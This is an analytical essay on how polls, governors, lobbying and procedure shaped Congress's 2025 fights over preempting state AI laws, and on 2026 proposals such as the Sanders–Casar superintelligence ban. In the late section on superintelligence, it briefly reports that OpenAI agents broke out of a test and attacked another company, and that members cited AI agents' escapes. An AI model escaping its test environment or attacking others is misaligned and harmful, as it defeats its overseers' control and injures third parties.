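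Of the polls on the defence bill, only YouGov's and TechNet's could have reached members in time, and their results were opposite. Demand Progress published its poll three days after Scalise had given up his attempt. The group was pressing the Democratic leaders, and Hakeem Jeffries had said that week that the issue had not yet reached "the leadership level". By the day of the release, Jeffries could at most commit to opposing the next attempt.

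*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Republicans in Congress had persuaded Trump to hold back a draft executive order while they looked for a bill to which they could attach preemption. When they failed to find one, he signed the order. It directs the administration to challenge state AI laws in court and makes some federal grants depend on compliance. Populists in his movement tried to change the text at the last minute but failed, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). Several dozen child-safety groups had asked him not to sign in a letter of 5 December, which appears in the Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025).

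Opposition to blocking the states differed by only two points between YouGov's June and November polls, and the Tech Oversight Project's poll found much the same level a week after the order. Over the same seven months, the House passed a block, the Senate removed it, House leaders revived and then abandoned it, and the president put part of it into effect. Because public opinion barely changed, it cannot explain why these results differed. Polls could still have mattered by telling members what voters already thought, but that is a narrower claim than saying that the public stopped preemption.

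### Who cited the polls

The polls' sponsors cited them most. When Common Sense Media published the Echelon poll, its chief executive, James Steyer, gave three reasons to remove the moratorium. He said first that a ban on state laws had no place in a budget bill, then that it would leave families without protection, and last that "the American people hate it".

Demand Progress used its results to warn members about re-election. In the Tavern survey, 61% of Democratic voters said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who backed preemption, and 15% said they would be more likely, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. Respondents were answering about a single issue, and most of those Democrats would presumably still choose the Democrat over a Republican in November, so the issue would matter more in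 a primary.

Members who opposed preemption could cite evidence of opposition other than polls. Sen. Markey's office sent a letter on 20 November urging Senate Democrats to reject a defence bill that contained the moratorium. It cited the 99 to 1 vote and the objections that governors, attorneys general, state lawmakers and advocates had made earlier in the year. The vote was stronger evidence for persuading senators than a survey, because it recorded what they themselves had done five months earlier. On 26 November, Rep. Matsui's office (2025) objected that the draft order would override decisions by state legislatures and local governments.

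On the other side, TechNet reported that 75% wanted a single national policy, but its supporters in Congress had arguments that did not rely on public opinion. In Washington Reporter's *Inside the House GOP divide on a federal AI moratorium* (2025), most of the 13 House Republicans interviewed favoured a federal moratorium, and at least three opposed it or had concerns. Michael Baumgartner of Washington, who had introduced a bill in September for a temporary moratorium, warned that California's large market would let its politicians set AI rules for everyone during a race with China. Industry-friendly advertising used the same argument.

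Members also use polls in ways that leave no public record. A member might show one to a nervous colleague or mention it to a donor, and a party leader's staff might read one before deciding that a provision is not worth a fight. Members choose arguments for press releases and letters that they think will persuade other people, and these may differ from what persuaded the members themselves.

### The FabrizioWard memo

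The memo of 18 December came from FabrizioWard, the firm of Bob Ward and Tony Fabrizio, who was Trump's chief pollster in three presidential campaigns. The firm reported that more than 80% of voters would support a national law requiring AI companies to take "reasonable steps to reduce risk to minors", such as sexual exploitation, drug use and self-harm. Mediaite's *Longtime Trump Pollster Reveals Ugly Forecast for Republicans Heading Into 2026* focused mainly on the memo's bad news for the party, a seven-point Democratic lead in the vote for Congress. The firm told Republicans they could turn that deficit into a 13-point lead by backing these protections.

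But the firm contrasted national standards with "the minority view arguing for state-by-state regulations", rather than contrasting a child-protection law with having no rules. A Republican who followed the advice would protect children while opposing separate state rules.

Building America's Future, a conservative non-profit, commissioned a poll of 1,000 registered voters conducted from 15 to 17 December (Reyner, *Fabrizio Poll*, 2025). Voters preferred one national standard set by the federal government to letting each state set its own, by 53% to 33%. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*, the group had bought a six-figure advertising campaign a few weeks earlier urging Congress to override state laws, with an advertisement that blamed "liberal states" for losing ground to China.

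That article describes the group as funded by Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, and other donors. *Musk-Linked ‘Dark Money’ Group Got a $75 Million Anonymous Donation* (Shaw, 2025) reports that, according to The Wall Street Journal, tens of millions of dollars from Musk passed through the group in 2022. In 2024 the group raised about $99.8 million, including $74.5 million from one donor whose name the law allows it to withhold. None of this shows who paid for the AI poll a year later, but a member of Congress who received the memo had good reason to ask.

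Because voters could decline to choose, 53% is a better measure of support for a national standard than TechNet's 71% to 76%. It also comes closest to confirming TechNet's finding from outside the trade association, though the group's connection to Musk makes it less independent. Tavern got a different answer when it also offered a federal minimum that states could add to, an option FabrizioWard's question didn't include.

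The claim about votes is much weaker. A shift from seven points behind to thirteen ahead would require one voter in ten to switch from the Democrats to the Republicans. Neither Mediaite nor Reyner gives the question that produced the 13-point lead. Pollsters usually get such numbers by asking people to imagine a candidate who holds a popular position, and a real Democratic opponent would quickly say they wanted to protect children too.

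The memo came too late to influence either fight of 2025. It could have influenced the next one, since the White House combined a national standard with protections for minors in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, and asked Congress not to block states from enforcing general laws that protect children. But Trump had already told his staff in the December order, four days before FabrizioWard began interviewing, that their proposal to Congress should not override state child-safety laws. At most, the firm supplied numbers for a bargain the White House already had in mind.

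Others then used polling to promote the bargain. Jon Schweppe, a senior adviser at the American Principles Project, a conservative campaign group, cited a recent poll and argued that age checks and some protection from chatbots would make it more appealing to both the public and groups like his. The polling may have influenced the terms on which some conservatives would accept preemption, although his group had already wanted age checks for years.

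### Other explanations for the two defeats

The letters from governors and attorneys general fit the timing best. Seventeen Republican governors wrote four days before the Senate vote, and the attorneys general wrote a week before Scalise backed down. They also stood to lose their own powers, and it is hard to accuse a Republican senator of helping the Democrats for siding with a Republican governor. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called the November plan a subsidy to Big Tech. But governors also objected to the executive order, and Trump still signed it. They seem to have much more influence over members of Congress from their own states than over a president who has made up his mind.

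Child-safety groups were active on all the same dates, so timing cannot separate their influence from that of the polls. Common Sense Media both lobbied senators and paid for a poll, so a senator who credited it might have meant its experts, its members or its poll results. House members were also hearing about chatbots harming children while their leaders tried to add preemption to the defence bill, as the Institute for Family Studies' *The Federal Government Is Becoming an Agent of AI Chaos* (2025) points out. Creators' groups had a more specific path to influence, through Blackburn. Her state's law on copied voices mattered to Nashville's music business, and her compromise with Cruz tried to exempt such laws. Her withdrawal from that compromise explains the timing of the moratorium's defeat better than anything else on the timeline.

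Divisions among Republicans are a large part of why House leaders gave up on putting the plan in the defence bill in December. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed it, as did several governors. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, said afterwards that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had made the idea "toxic" by failing twice, according to Tech Oversight's *Ending Public Funding for Big Tech AI*. If he was right, the July defeat contributed to the December one, because members remembered that 99 senators had voted against a similar plan.

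Procedure also mattered. Reconciliation provisions had to be tied to the budget, so Cruz offered states money to pause their AI laws. The defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Markey wanted Democrats to refuse it if it included preemption. House leaders therefore risked delaying a bill that Congress must pass every year, over a provision that divided their own party.

Industry spending points in the other direction. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported in October that a new non-profit, Build American AI, would advertise for federal rather than state rules. The non-profit is an offshoot of Leading the Future, an industry-backed political fund. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, oversaw a $10 million campaign for preemption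 and was reportedly at the White House shortly before Trump endorsed the idea in November. The money may help explain why the proposal came back and why the president adopted it, but it did not secure a vote in Congress in 2025.

The industry has since turned to elections. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million on dozens of races. The AI company Anthropic had announced $20 million for a group on the other side. A member who votes against preemption after 2025 has to weigh polls against the risk of hostile advertising, which senators had less reason to fear in July 2025.

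### What would show that a poll mattered?

The clearest evidence would be a statement by a member or an aide, preferably in a document from the time, that a poll had changed the office's position. A change of position soon after an office received a poll would be weaker evidence, but stronger if similar offices that had not received it kept their positions. It would also be evidence if senators from the states where opposition was strongest changed position first, but nobody could check that without polls in individual states.

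The public accounts of the two fights contain no such admission, and the polls' sponsors did not publish which offices received their results. The closest is a claim by Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safety laws. After the defence bill dropped preemption, he said that a "widespread and powerful" movement had won because Americans wanted safeguards for children. His group's press release listed the movement's members as state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. Carson cited public opinion to explain why they cared, but he did not name a member of Congress whom it had persuaded.

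These facts fit a modest effect better than a large one or none. Polls gave Republican opponents of the moratorium evidence that their own voters tended to agree with them, and gave undecided senators a reason to think that removing it was politically safe. But the governors' letter did both at the same time, and senators knew the names on it. Without the polls, the Senate would probably still have removed the moratorium after Blackburn's withdrawal, perhaps by a smaller margin.

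### Superintelligence in Congress before and after the 2025 survey

Congress held no comparable vote on superintelligence that the polls could have influenced. Some members were already worried about losing control of AI. At the end of September 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have made developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal programme that tested for dangers including loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's survey cannot have prompted the bill, because Bryson Gillette was still conducting the interviews. Testing is also a much milder measure than the prohibition in the institute's statement.

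Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went further in 2026. With Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, he proposed stopping the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about that bill mentions the institute's 2025 statement. Sanders drew much of his evidence from the industry. A March 2026 bill text from his office quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic saying they would support a pause or a slowdown if others joined in.

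On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, which suggests that the 2025 campaign had achieved little in Congress by then. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

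*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, did not mention a poll. Sanders and Casar argued for the ban by citing events, especially the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July and attacked another company, and promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt development if it became unsafe.

Six days after Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, published a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters. It found 68% in favour of the ban and 25% against, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. The Common Dreams article leaves out who paid for the poll and the exact question. The results came too late to have led Sanders and Casar to propose the ban, although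 the sponsors may have known that earlier surveys had found similar support.

The 68% is also hard to interpret because it covers two policies at once, a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Some respondents may have wanted only the pause. The Future of Life Institute's 64% had a similar problem. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey of June 2026 preferred mandatory guardrails to a temporary ban by three to one. Those voters might well support the Sanders and Casar bill for its safety rules and accept the ban along with them. They answered before the public learned of the July attack, so some may have changed their minds.

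It also matters what respondents thought they were banning. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, at first defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That would cover AI as good as a person, which Bryson Gillette's respondents had been much less inclined to prohibit than superhuman AI. It might even have covered a model OpenAI released on the day the plan was announced, which the company's president said could qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that equals human reasoning. By the time they published the bill on 23 September, Sanders and Casar had narrowed the definition to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.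 Data for Progress had finished its poll before that change.

Employees at leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The article described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Brendan Steinhauser, an ally on the issue who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Trump had told the United Nations the day before that he would encourage superintelligence.

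Other members responded to the summer's incidents with smaller steps. On the day Sanders announced his plan, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill for voluntary guidelines on AI agents, according to Common Dreams. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, citing escapes by AI agents. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, appealed to public opinion when he called for an agreement with China, saying that Americans were "deeply concerned" about AI, but he gave no figure in that remark.

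### Why it is easier to stop a provision than to pass a law

The senators who removed the moratorium did not have to agree on a reason. Some wanted to protect musicians, some cared about children or states' rights, and most Democrats disliked the whole bill. A poll suits that kind of coalition because voters can also tell a pollster they oppose the moratorium without explaining why.

Supporters of a new law have to agree on what it says, which body enforces it and what it costs, but the public's agreement doesn't extend to those details. In the Fox News poll that Balara reported in December 2025, voters overwhelmingly wanted caution but split over who should regulate AI. A member of Congress can accept that voters want caution and still vote against every bill a colleague writes, truthfully saying that voters never chose its regulator or its definitions.

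TechNet, on the opposite side of the debate, had the same difficulty. It had the most lopsided poll result on preemption, but Congress did not pass the new federal law its members needed. Their opponents only needed things to stay as they were.

The executive order reversed those positions. Once Trump signed it, undoing it required a court ruling or an act of Congress that he would have to sign. After months of urging people to phone their representatives to oppose a ban, 5 Calls' *Protect State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) began urging them to request strong federal rules. Senator Brian Schatz and Representative Don Beyer, both Democrats, worked to block the order. Axios thought Republicans were unlikely to join, even though many agreed that states should be able to regulate AI while there were no federal standards. These Republicans shared the majority view in the polls but did not want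 to vote against their president.

Sanders and Casar face the same vote thresholds with a far more ambitious bill. They want it to be a priority if Democrats win both chambers in November 2026. Even then, it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
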